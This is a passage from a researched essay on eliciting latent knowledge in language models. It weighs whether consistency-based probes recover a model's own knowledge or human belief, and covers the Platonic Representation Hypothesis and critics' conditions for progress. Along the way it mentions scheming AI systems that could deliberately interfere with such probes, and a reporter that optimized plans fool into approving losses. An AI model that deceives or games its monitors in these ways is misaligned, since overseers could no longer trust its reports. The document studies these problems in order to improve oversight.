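A benchmark supports one explanation over another only if they predict different results, so a developer who tests a method on similar questions with known answers can't simply assume that the result carries over. Suppose the developer thinks a probe is equally likely to have found the model's knowledge or human belief. On 1,000 questions that people answer correctly, both kinds of probe would score 1,000, so a perfect score leaves the odds even. Ten questions that most people confidently get wrong, but the developer can answer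 correctly, would be far more informative because the two probes would disagree on all ten.

A test question is therefore useful when the testers know more about it than the people whose beliefs the model may be representing. The "quirky" models with planted errors create such questions artificially. Canavan and colleagues recommend that future work use datasets with the difficulties of the intended application, but warn that a method that overcomes the difficulties in their own datasets could still meet others in real use. For example, they did not study scheming AI systems, which might deliberately interfere with the method.

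Comparing seeds and methods may not reveal the problem either, because every run could find a feature for human belief, as happened with Alice's stated opinion. Such a feature is useful to the model and likely to be prominent.

### Whether average cases are enough

Christiano and colleagues ask for a method that works however training shapes a model. Burns does not, because he thinks incidental regularities of deep learning will be very helpful and possibly necessary, and a guarantee for every conceivable network could not rely on them. Most safety measures in other fields also work only under normal conditions, and a monitor that catches half of all serious problems is much better than none.

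Christiano and colleagues attribute two hopes to people who are optimistic about AI safety. One is that training on easy questions will generalise to honest answers on hard ones. The other is that weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, will help to solve the problem before stronger systems arrive. They aim for a solution that works in the worst case because they don't want to depend on either hope, especially if progress is fast or the response to it is uncoordinated. Even without a solution, they think the theory would help experimenters know which failures to look for.

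The value of average accuracy depends on how the questions arise. In the vault, a search chooses the plans. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 50 protect the diamond, and the reporter approves all 50 but also wrongly approves one in 10,000 of the others. The reporter is right 99.99% of the time, but about 100 of the roughly 150 plans it approves, or two thirds, lose the diamond. A more powerful search that finds more ways to fool the reporter raises this proportion.

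A probe is much easier to trust if it only flags ordinary outputs for a person to investigate and nothing selects outputs for their ability to pass it. Average accuracy is then a sensible measure, and the objection is strong. But Farquhar and colleagues think that CCS has provided no positive evidence for unsupervised methods even in average cases, and that features for other agents' beliefs will probably cause problems there too.

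### Whether the bias carries over to other models

If a bias holds across models, a method tested on current models could be used on future ones. Burns gives one reason to expect this. An unsupervised method treats all questions alike, so its success on questions people can answer may be meaningful evidence of how well it works on questions they can't.

He also describes a gap in this argument. Current models may contain only one truth-like feature, which corresponds roughly to what a human would say is true. A future model might contain a second feature for what the model itself takes to be true. Finding the only such feature in a current model doesn't show which one the same method would find in a model that has both.

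Further training may also change what there is to find in a model. The commenter who argued that a model like Chinchilla has no knowledge of its own thinks it might develop something like that knowledge if it is trained to play one consistent character, such as an honest assistant. If so, tests run before that training would be weak evidence about the model afterward.

#### The convergence hypothesis

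The Platonic Representation Hypothesis offers a broader reason for confidence. According to the summary in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues expect models to converge, as they grow and improve, towards a shared representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world. If they do, a bias measured on one capable model might also hold for the next, because both would contain nearly the same representation.

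There is evidence that the representations of different networks partly converge. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites studies from 2015 to 2019 in which networks with different starting weights often developed features with similar functions. Huh and colleagues also compared image models with text models and found that their representations became more alike as the models became more capable.

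Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned how much of this similarity is real. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models, and comparisons that combine many layers, can inflate similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those from randomly permuted data. After the correction, similarity largely stopped growing with model size on measures that compare whole representations. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Similarity still grew on measures of whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. So as models get larger, their representations become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart the inputs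 are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks such criteria from weak to strong. On its analysis, the hypothesis is that models agree at the strongest level, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is near the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects on philosophical grounds that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlations, so apparent agreement need not mean that the models represent the same reality.

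*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture and concludes that learning makes representations differ more. This is good evidence that a high CKA need not come from learning about the world, but weaker evidence that trained models have nothing important in common, since they might agree for different reasons than untrained models do. The paper says its results limit the hypothesis but do not refute it.

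The difference between neighbours and distances matters for finding what a model knows. Suppose two models each encode, in perpendicular directions, whether a statement is true and whether people believe it, and all four combinations are equally common.

| | Truth | Human belief | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ±3 | ±1 | Truth |
| Model B | ±1 | ±3 | Human belief |

In each model the statements form four tight clusters, and every statement can have exactly the same nearest neighbours in both. But PCA returns truth in model A and human belief in model B, and so does k-means with two clusters if it finds its best solution. Linear CKA does reflect the difference. Ignoring the small spread within clusters, it is (3² + 3²)/(9² + 1²) = 18/82, or about 0.22. Two models can therefore agree on nearest neighbours, the form of convergence that survived the correction, even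 when what these methods find is completely reversed.

If models converged more strongly, a result on one would apply to others, but they might all converge on the arrangement in model B. People's beliefs are part of the world, so a model with an accurate picture of the world would represent them too.

### What would change the critics' minds

In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues reported a poll of five of their paper's six authors. Those polled were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies. They were 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general, which leaves considerable room for a better method. They considered a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge somewhere between very, very difficult and approximately impossible, though they mostly agreed that partial solutions were hard but possible.

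They named three findings that would substantially change their minds about unsupervised methods based on consistency:

- a demonstration, from the internal mechanism of a network, that an agent encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates;
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will identify the agent's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered.

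They considered it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge in a distinct way. Later results are mixed. The quirky models suggest that a correct answer and a character's answer can coexist in separable form, but many of the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed when a model played a character with false beliefs. The probes that failed evidently did not isolate the model's own knowledge, though a distinct encoding could still exist. Neither result identifies a mechanism that marks some knowledge as the model's own.

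Mutual predictability is some progress towards a better loss because it excludes arbitrary answers. But it could still favour human belief, since models may well apply that concept confidently. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues also limits what rewards for behaviour can achieve without a favourable bias. They suggest training with feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Such feedback could in principle distinguish two reporters that give the same answers for different reasons.

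Researchers would first have to know what the interpretability method itself has found. Among the methods that predict a language model's beliefs, Friedl and colleagues cite activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025. An activation oracle is a language model trained to explain activations in words, so it is much like the reporter in the SmartVault. It could describe what the activations encode or produce the explanation that its training would have rewarded.

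The most direct test available is to plant knowledge in a model and see whether a method recovers it. Friedl and colleagues call for more of these models, known as model organisms. Researchers know what they planted, so they can check the method's output against it, which meets the third condition for those facts. To extend the result to knowledge from ordinary training, they would have to show that a model stores that knowledge in the same way as planted facts.
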